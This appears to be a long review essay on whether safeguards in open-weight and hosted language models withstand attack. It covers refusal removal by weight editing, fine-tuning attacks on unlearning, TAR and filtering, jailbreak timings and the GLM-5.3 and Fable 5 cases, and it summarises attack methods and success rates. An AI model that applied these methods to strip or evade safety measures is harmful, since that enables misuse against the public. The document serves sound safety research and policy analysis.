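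SEAM failed most clearly. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the SEAM version gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests before any attack and to between 73% and 96% after direct editing. Editing lowered its score on a general-knowledge exam by only 1.5 points when the team used one edit for every question. TAR held up better, with attack success rates of 26% to 62% after editing in the main experiment.

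The 97% at the top of the range comes from a model with neither defence. The highest figure for a defended model is 96%, which the study's abstract gives as the top figure. "Below 10%" doesn't always hold either, because TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of one set of requests without any attack. The results for TAR are also unstable, with two of the study's tables giving 33% and 77% for what seems to be the same attack on the same set of requests.

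Kuo and colleagues also tried up to 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as a success if any version worked. A version chosen at random succeeded on only 4–5% of requests against SEAM, but success rose to 70–96% when the team first tested the versions on practice requests and kept the best ten. Anyone who holds the weights can run these tests in private, so the higher figures are probably closer to what a patient attacker would achieve.

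A separate experiment compared fine-tuning with direct editing on the same set of requests. Fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time against the undefended model, 73% against SEAM, and 50% against TAR. Editing succeeded 99%, 98%, and 83% of the time, respectively. A developer that tested TAR only by fine-tuning would have concluded that it cut attack success by about a third, and would have missed that editing, an easier attack, still worked on more than four in five requests.

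Kuo and colleagues think these defences fail because they assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. Models already learn much harmful knowledge from their original training text, and fine-tuning often only removes the refusals that keep them from sharing it. A defence that makes harmful training difficult therefore may not stop someone who can get at the knowledge without training. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that attacks needing no change to the weights work against all the major current open-weight models, so the weakness isn't confined to small models with experimental defences.

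White-box tests are therefore useful even when developers expect most attackers to fine-tune. They can reveal an easier way around a defence that looks strong against fine-tuning. They also help developers work out why a model is safe. If a model starts answering dangerous questions correctly after an edit that added no information, it must already have had the knowledge, and only its refusals kept it from answering. Fine-tuning gives weaker evidence of this, because the model may have learned something from the new examples.

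A model that resists direct editing may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning did more damage than their attack on internal activity in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models and compressing them among the other changes that can weaken safeguards, and note that researchers haven't yet tested these systematically against defences meant to resist tampering. Before concluding that a safeguard offers any protection, a developer has to test it against all these kinds of changes, or at least those that need the fewest resources.

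### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Developers may also learn about ordinary jailbreaks from white-box tests. People keep inventing new prompts after a model's release, and an evaluator can't test those in advance. Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could stand in for these future prompts.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight methods to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved versions at different points in this training and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five methods that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model itself, then measured how much its accuracy rose on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

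The UK government's AI Security Institute then provided a harder test, a private attack hidden from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This result was weaker but still useful, because evaluators want to know about attacks they haven't seen. If a model still does badly at hazardous biology after its developer fine-tunes it for that purpose, a new prompt probably won't make it do much better.

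Gentler kinds of tampering were too weak to serve as a worst case, but several of them tended to work on the same models as the input attacks. Che and colleagues used a simple statistical model to predict how well the most successful input attack would do against each model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when they used only results from other input attacks, and 0.83 when they added tampering results. The variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%, a modest gain for tests that take less computing than the input attacks.

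The evidence is narrow. All 65 models came from one original, and many were successive versions from the same training run, so they aren't 65 independent cases. The main experiment also measured whether attacks could recover suppressed knowledge, which isn't quite the same as getting past a refusal. When the team repeated the experiment on refusals, fine-tuning again tended to do better than the input attacks, but the nine models tested were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

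For an open-weight release, the direct result of a fine-tuning test matters more than what it predicts about prompts, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model doesn't need a clever prompt. That prediction is more useful while the model is available only through an API. A high score after fine-tuning shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that any prompt will elicit it, so the score could overestimate what API customers could do. A low score gives some reassurance about prompts that nobody has written yet.

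### Whom refusals still stop

Because refusals can be bypassed in so many ways, it is reasonable to ask whether they stop anyone. Tse and colleagues describe four types of people who might misuse an open-weight model. Ordinary users don't change the weights and depend on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have one machine and can use public tools for fine-tuning and editing. Professional teams can carry out full fine-tuning and build larger systems around a model. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to those of the model's developer.

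Refusals are a small obstacle to everyone except ordinary users. A skilled developer with a suitable graphics chip could repeat Young's median search in 18 minutes, and professional teams and well-resourced actors also have more powerful methods. If anything holds these groups back, it is gaps in the model's knowledge.

Ordinary users are the people refusals might stop, but they can download a copy of the model with the refusals already removed. How much refusals protect against these users therefore depends on how easily they can find a working copy.

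Many stripped models are already available. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of them suitable for home computers. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 stripped models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 180 million in total. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, and the two studies' model counts don't show a trend because they searched and counted differently.

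The supply also grew quickly after direct editing became easier. Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, stripping a model took working knowledge of its internals. Then a new tool automated most of the process. People had been publishing about 89 original stripped models a month, and in the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. The number of people or groups publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

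It is less clear that this extra supply led to more use. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for software that used or recommended stripped models. New applications of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, before the editing tool came out and at about the time stripped models became easier to install and run. The timing can't prove what caused the growth, but it fits the invented example, in which a cheaper way to edit a model doesn't help someone who can already download a good stripped copy.

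10a Labs classified 25% of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers intended them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the other 75% as ambiguous. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the split is approximate. The figures count software that people offered to others and don't measure the harm anyone did with it.

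Removing the originals wouldn't solve the problem. People had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, usually under other accounts and sometimes on other sites. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies remained in circulation. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the copies, however. A hosting site that wanted to reduce the supply would probably achieve more by acting on those accounts than by pursuing more than a thousand producers, most of whom published only one model.

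Not every stripped copy works well. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. If the free copy in the invented case worked at that rate, using it would cost $1,350, and the attacker could still save $197 by editing the model instead. Better editing methods can therefore matter even when stripped copies exist, especially if those copies work poorly or nobody has yet stripped the model the attacker wants.

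Refusals are most likely to stop casual misusers who give up when a model refuses, and ordinary users of the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and 41% of the repositories 10a Labs found held much smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But ordinary users don't need their own hardware. One company in the 10a Labs study sells access to models with their refusals removed through its own API, and charges $0.20 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for one of them.

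## Whether safeguards can survive access to the weights

Someone with a suitable graphics chip can remove a model's refusals in minutes, so a safeguard that stops them has to limit what the model can do. Researchers have tried suppressing dangerous knowledge after a model learns it, training the model so that later fine-tuning can't restore it, and keeping hazardous material out of the training text.

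Researchers usually express tamper resistance as the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. In each step, the attacker runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. More steps mean more work for the attacker, but the count doesn't measure what the computing costs, how hard suitable examples are to find, or how much skill the attack takes.

### Suppressing knowledge after training

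Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Many "unlearning" methods train a finished model so that hazardous text produces scrambled numbers, while other text produces the same numbers as before. The model then does little better than guessing on questions about the hazardous subject. Unlearning might survive access to the weights better than refusals do, because the model no longer seems to contain the answers that a refusal would withhold.

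In practice, fine-tuning quickly restores the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the unlearning method RMU to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score then averaged 64.9% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. In their review of the field, Casper and colleagues say that dozens of steps of malicious fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best unlearning methods.

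Unlearning probably blocks a model's use of its knowledge without removing much of it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found good evidence for this by fine-tuning several protected models on Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal activity, rapidly stopped working. Models that had never learned the hazardous material didn't improve after the same training, so the articles can't have supplied the missing knowledge. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own harmless documents could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

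### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa's team tried to make unlearning last with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning and repeats three steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the hazardous knowledge the copy has recovered.
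3. Adjust the original model so that a similar attack would recover less, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.

For biology, the training tries to make this total as small as possible:

4 × (penalty for knowledge recovered after a simulated attack) + 1 × (penalty for getting worse at ordinary text)

TAR might last because, in principle, it starts the attacker from weights where the usual small adjustments don't lead back to the dangerous knowledge. When the team rewarded the model for making large errors after an attack, the model learned to make enormous errors during the attacker's first few steps but then recovered. Rewarding it for staying uncertain between possible next words worked much better, and the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

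After the same 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on hazardous biology, compared with 64.9% for RMU. Its scores on chemical weapons and cyberattacks stayed within four points of guessing. But across the three subjects, TAR lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge exam by an average of 10.6 points. It also did much less to protect refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against attacks that differed from the ones it had trained on, including some that changed only a small set of added weights.

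### When someone else runs the attack

When developers test their own safeguard, they choose the attacks, and small choices can determine the result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise, mostly using attacks that the creators had said these defences could resist.

The RepNoise paper had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code gave the model those examples in the same order every time. Qi's team used the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They found that chance differences between runs could make RepNoise or TAR fail. Other small changes, such as using different training software or rewording the template around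 each test question, could also produce drastically different results.

The version of the TAR paper that Qi's team examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but a later version, which cites their re-test, claims hundreds. Casper and colleagues also find this pattern across the field. Creators of defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best result that other people's attacks have confirmed is several hundred steps.

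Qi and colleagues also question what these tests measure. A model's score on a standard exam about hazardous subjects can be unrelated to whether it has lost the knowledge, and models that have supposedly unlearned something often keep it in an easily recoverable form. They still think such defences may make some attacks harder, but they object to broad claims based on a narrow set of tests.

Most tests of durability are also narrow because they use only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this leaves out attacks that need fewer resources and work by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks without fine-tuning could get past defences designed to resist fine-tuning.

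### Leaving the material out

If suppression fails because the knowledge is still in the model, the obvious alternative is never to teach it. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering project, says suppressing knowledge after training could plausibly work only where people use a model through interfaces its developer monitors. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data, so training never adjusts the weights to predict them, and an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

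O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text, the last 50 billion in a final phase with a larger share of instructional and specialist material.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two key terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. In the second, a small classifier trained to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text decided whether to discard each flagged document. More than 90% of documents were not flagged, so the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

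The team compared a strong filter, which discarded everything the word list flagged, with a weaker one that also used the classifier in the final phase. The strong filter removed 8.4% of main-phase documents and 9.4% of final-phase documents. The classifier would have kept almost half of the final-phase documents that the strong filter removed, so the strong filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science.

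The result was hard to measure because someone could score 46% on the usual hazardous-biology exam by choosing the longest answer to every question. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as they would have by guessing.

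The attackers then fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, changing all the weights in two runs and only a small added set in the other two. The filtered models' scores could rise but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. The filtered models also resisted tampering better than the alternatives in every other test except one, an attack on internal activity scored by multiple choice.

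The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge (excluding biology), everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The team cautions that removing so much text could have effects that these tests don't detect.

Adding false information worked less well than leaving out true information. Mixing deliberately incorrect biology into the training text often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology exam. The team suspects that even incorrect text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

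Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested other researchers' models trained on text from which toxic and harmful content had been filtered, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A precise technical fact may appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey from almost any text. So a developer can't expect filtering to make refusals survive fine-tuning.

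### Supplying the missing facts

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but every defence failed when attackers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

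How much this matters depends on what a model adds to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and a model with knowledge of a subject may likewise find and combine information better than one without it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

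The test also made the task easy, because each summary contained the answer to a single question. A real project would need facts from many sources, some of them wrong or incomplete, and a model with gaps in its knowledge might not notice the errors. Good performance with summaries still shows that a developer can't rely on tests run without documents, but it doesn't show that a filtered model with a search engine is as dangerous as an unfiltered one.

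### Why removing information isn't enough

When the filtering results came out in August 2025, a University of Oxford announcement (2025) quoted Stephen Casper saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* why that conclusion doesn't follow from removing the information.

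Their argument separates what a model reveals now from how quickly it can learn. They measure the first with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If the mutual information between a model's outputs and the right answers is zero, nobody can use those outputs to do better than guessing.

Suppose a model multiplies its input *x* by two weights, *a* and *b*. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is to repeat it, so the model is correct when *a* × *b* = 1. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The usual training method adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would reduce the error. One full-sized step changes *a* from 0 to 1 and leaves *b* alone, which makes the model correct on every input.

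Now suppose the developer releases the model with both weights at 0. It still outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing, but the same training method never makes progress, because changing either weight alone has no effect while the other is 0. The two releases contain equally little information, so a developer couldn't tell from that information alone whether its model would recover in a single step of this training or never recover.

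For a filtered model, the equivalent of *b* = 1 is everything else it has learned. Leaving documents out of training ensures that the weights contain nothing from those documents, but it doesn't remove the ordinary biology, chemistry and language that would help the model learn their contents quickly. A trained chemist can likewise learn about an unfamiliar compound faster than a beginner.

The mathematics also shows that recovery speed can depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training starts from. In the two-weight model, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both multiply the input by 6, but adding 0.1 to the first weight raises that multiplier by 0.3 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. Large models also have many sets of weights that give identical outputs but respond differently to training, and anyone who holds the weights can switch between some of them with little computation.

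Rosati and colleagues tried this on the Deep Ignorance models with the strong filter and with no filter. They rewrote some weights without changing any outputs, using no training or data. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on 1,172 hazardous-biology exam questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the results from three runs.

| Version | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score on training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
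|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model's weights removed its disadvantage on the training questions. The last row is more worrying for anyone judging a safeguard, because the unfiltered model still had all its knowledge, but after the rewriting it looked slightly more tamper-resistant than the filtered one. A developer could get a good result in the same way, even by accident, and an attacker could reverse the rewriting with almost no effort.

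The paper's introduction goes too far in calling the earlier tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. On unseen questions, the filtered model's disadvantage shrank from 14.7 points to 6.0, and with only 100 questions and three runs it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real. The attack also used exam questions instead of the scientific papers used in the original attack, and it lasted 293 steps instead of up to 10,000. It drew on the full exam, including the roughly one-third of questions that O'Brien's team had dropped as too easy to guess, so some of the improvement may have come from better exam technique.

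The paper's discussion makes the narrower, more defensible claim that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack, but a developer can't prove that they will by showing that the information is gone. A guarantee would also have to limit how the attacker can train the model. Repeating the full 10,000-step attack on rewritten weights would be the best way to find out how much of filtering's advantage lasts, but nobody has done this yet.

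### What a developer would have to show

People who want release to depend on lasting safeguards need a claim that testers could prove wrong. Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. Someone with more time or better tools might still open it, but a buyer can compare the 15 minutes with how long the police take to arrive. A similar claim about a model would have to state the attacks, the attacker's budget and the capability the attacker failed to obtain.

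The attacks should include fine-tuning on hazardous papers, on exam questions and on harmless text, training all the weights in some runs and only a small added set in others. Testers should also try direct editing, prompts, attacks on the model's internal activity, and giving the model documents or a search engine. They have to combine these methods, since a combination defeated every defence in the Deep Ignorance study, and they should be free to rewrite the weights first. Chance affects the results, so they should repeat each attack and report the most successful run as well as the average, because an attacker needs only one success.

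The budget should cover money, time, data and skill. The 10,000-step attack on Deep Ignorance took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing isn't much of an obstacle, because anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good data. The set of exams and documents they used in their attack cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much effort a successful attack needs, and the data obstacle would disappear if someone published a suitable collection.

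An attacker can also use AI to get around a safeguard. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a model can do the engineering this takes, tamper resistance mostly just increases the resources an attacker needs. A test should therefore give attackers the best AI tools available, and the developer should expect the result to go out of date as those tools improve.

The safeguard has to withstand the best-funded group likely to publish its work, or at least delay that group long enough to be useful, because one person can restore the knowledge and share the altered model. A budget based on what an ordinary misuser could afford would therefore be too small. A cost of $100,000, for example, would deter almost every individual, but if one group pays it and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $10 a person.

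To assess capability, testers should measure how well the altered model helps with the dangerous task when documents and search are available. Refusal rates don't measure this, and neither does an exam that people can pass by guessing. The most useful comparisons are with an otherwise identical model that has no safeguard and, to judge marginal risk, with the best open-weight model already available.

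A developer might then claim, "Three outside teams each had six months, $500,000 and the best available AI tools. None of them got our model to help with these tasks better than existing open models do." The figures are invented, and someone would have to decide what budget is large enough for each danger. But outsiders could test such a claim, and a government could use it to see which attackers it still had to worry about. Casper and colleagues note that no existing set of tests covers the full range of tampering, which makes results from different developers hard to compare or trust.

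None of the safeguards described here meets this standard. TAR failed when other people attacked it, and unlearning on its own fails sooner. Filtering comes closest, but it doesn't stop a model from using documents it is given, and the October 2026 result casts doubt on how much it slows fine-tuning. A developer could reasonably count filtering as a modest reduction in risk, especially from people without good data, but couldn't yet use it to justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous with the knowledge restored. If release required lasting safeguards today, developers would have to withhold such models.

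### From small models to frontier ones

The main experiments on TAR and filtering used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Deep Ignorance models were weak even for their size, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the standard hazardous-biology exam. They handled only text and were not trained as chatbots. Leading open-weight models are far larger, can use search tools, and can carry out long tasks.

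Several of these differences probably make a large model harder to protect. It may need fewer examples to relearn a subject, and it can make better use of documents it receives. It might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones that the filter let through. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

Other differences help the developer. Fine-tuning a larger model takes more computing, although still very little compared with training it. Filtering also takes less computing relative to training, because the classifier reads each document once however large the model is. Filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model, so for a similar model ten times the size, trained on the same text, the figure would be about 0.08%. The developer could use some of the difference to run a better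 classifier and discard less harmless science.

The evidence from a large model is discouraging but hard to interpret. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI found in tests that the filtering it applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. They suggest that results may depend on the details of the filter, which developers rarely publish. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results.

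How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Biology is a fairly favourable case, because a developer can remove a broad field of specialised knowledge without much damage to the model's other abilities. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has been less durable for narrower scientific topics. They don't know whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

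A developer could get better evidence by training smaller versions of its model at several sizes, with and without the filter, and attacking them all in the same way. If the filter helped less as the models grew, the developer would have good reason not to rely on it at full size.

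## How much harder a closed model is to misuse

If a developer can't build safeguards that still work after people download the model, publishing its weights gives up whatever protection a hosted service would have provided. How much is lost depends on how well the host prevents jailbreaks. If anyone can jailbreak the closed model in ten minutes, attackers already have most of what its weights would give them, but publishing the weights makes misuse much easier if a jailbreak takes a specialist a full working day and the host blocks it soon afterwards.

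### What a host can do after launch

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to finish protecting it before the first download, but one that hosts a closed model can keep changing the protections while people use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the protections around GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI considers able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, runs classifiers (separate AI systems that flag dangerous use) around it, and checks past activity for abuse. For accounts that OpenAI judges to be high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests and the monitoring uses more context.

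On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training methods for this gain, so the added resistance is in the weights, and anyone who had the weights could probably remove it. OpenAI's post doesn't measure how often the account checks stop a determined attacker. A ban may only delay someone who can open another account.

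Hosts can also repair a flaw after someone finds it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

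People disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the episode is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get dangerous help from Fable 5. It still shows that a host can withdraw a model from every user, change its protections and restore it within three weeks, which nobody could do with Kimi K2.7.

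Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several partners. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easily an attacker could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating even if it works every time. This applies the idea of marginal risk to a single jailbreak, and a developer would learn much more from it than from an attack success rate. Assessors may also raise the rating if nobody can fix the flaw soon, which is true of any jailbreak that works on a downloaded model.

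Strong protections on hosted models also get in the way of honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would still reach only low-risk help. The repair added to the problem, since the new classifier flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. The suspension also cut off every customer for almost three weeks because of one government order. People running an open-weight model on their own machines don't face that risk.

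### Hours of expert work

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that works with leading companies to test their safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers have found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they have tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so an attacker who jailbreaks a model loses little of its ability.

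Some closed models now take longer to jailbreak. UK AISI compared two released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

But biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the testing team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies thinks these differences come mainly from how much companies invest in defence. In a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted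 attack, which supports his view.

A closed model is therefore not always much harder to misuse than an open one, since some companies don't build the strong defences that hosting makes possible. UK AISI's testers broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but about as fast as closed models from less careful companies. FAR.AI's summary of Davies' talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but that figure doesn't appear in the transcript, and a single ratio means little when closed models differ by a factor of 40. In the FAR.AI tests described earlier, simple attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded almost every time, even though the tests went through DeepSeek's own hosted service.

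More recent tests suggest that specialists can still break strong closed models within hours. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated its protections, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July 2026 launch of GPT-5.6. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had more access than ordinary customers.

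Fable 5 may have done better. On 30 June, three weeks after its release, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it, although the company thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

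Adaptive attacks need repeated attempts, which the model's host may notice. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's team sending thousands of automated prompts to one system before it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. An ordinary customer who did this would risk being banned, which is probably not a concern for a government tester working with the company. The hours that UK AISI reports may therefore understate the difficulty for a criminal, who has less skill and more to lose from failed attempts.

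In another way those hours overstate the difficulty, because only the first person has to find a jailbreak, and anyone they share it with can use it in minutes. But once a jailbreak circulates, the host can see it and block it for every user. When someone shares a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the developer can't make it refuse again.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Anthropic made the most direct recent comparison of an open model's safeguards with a closed model's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August could build working cyberattacks by itself, and how easily someone could get it to do so despite its training.

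*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the details of both tests. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.3's learned refusals were therefore blocking access to a real capability, unlike those of model A in the earlier invented example.

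To test the refusals, the team placed GLM-5.3 in a simulated setting and ran each of three kinds of attack 50 times per variant.

| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Safeguarded Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to send a prompt | 64% | Refused |
| Control over the model's output that Claude's API doesn't offer | 92% | Not possible through the API |
| Ability to edit the weights | 100% | Not possible |

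Fasano and colleagues accurately report that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but by Vonk's account they could try only the first attack on Claude. The second and third rows show the advantage of API access, which blocks attacks that anyone can run on a downloaded model. The first row shows that Claude's protections worked better than GLM-5.3's against one attack. Z.ai could reduce the 64% with better training, and a careless company could do just as badly with a closed model.

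The samples are also small. If the 64% is 32 successes in 50 runs, chance could easily have moved it by 13 points in either direction. If the team also ran the attack 50 times on Claude and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. A prompt that fails on Claude also doesn't show how well Claude would resist a specialist who spent a day adapting the attack to it, which is closer to what UK AISI measures.

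Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400, to remove GLM-5.3's refusals by editing its weights. The edits cut the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss of accuracy on science questions. The widely repeated figure of $1,200 is, as Vonk explains, Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before and would need only about 600 hours. Even 600 hours is far more than the 18 minutes Young needed on one chip, probably because GLM-5.3 is much larger than the models Young edited. But only one person has to do the editing, and modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of release.

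Anthropic says GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards", which slightly overstates the problem. The model refuses nine in ten openly harmful requests, which somewhat hinders casual misusers, and Vonk points out that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to finish its safety work. But the description is fair for anyone willing to look up a simple jailbreak.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company gains if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. Vonk, who often recommends running models locally, warns readers not to treat the study as proof that closed models are better, and notes that it ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Outsiders can check the study's GLM-5.3 results more thoroughly than its Claude results, because GLM-5.3's weights are public while Anthropic controls what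 outsiders may try on Claude.

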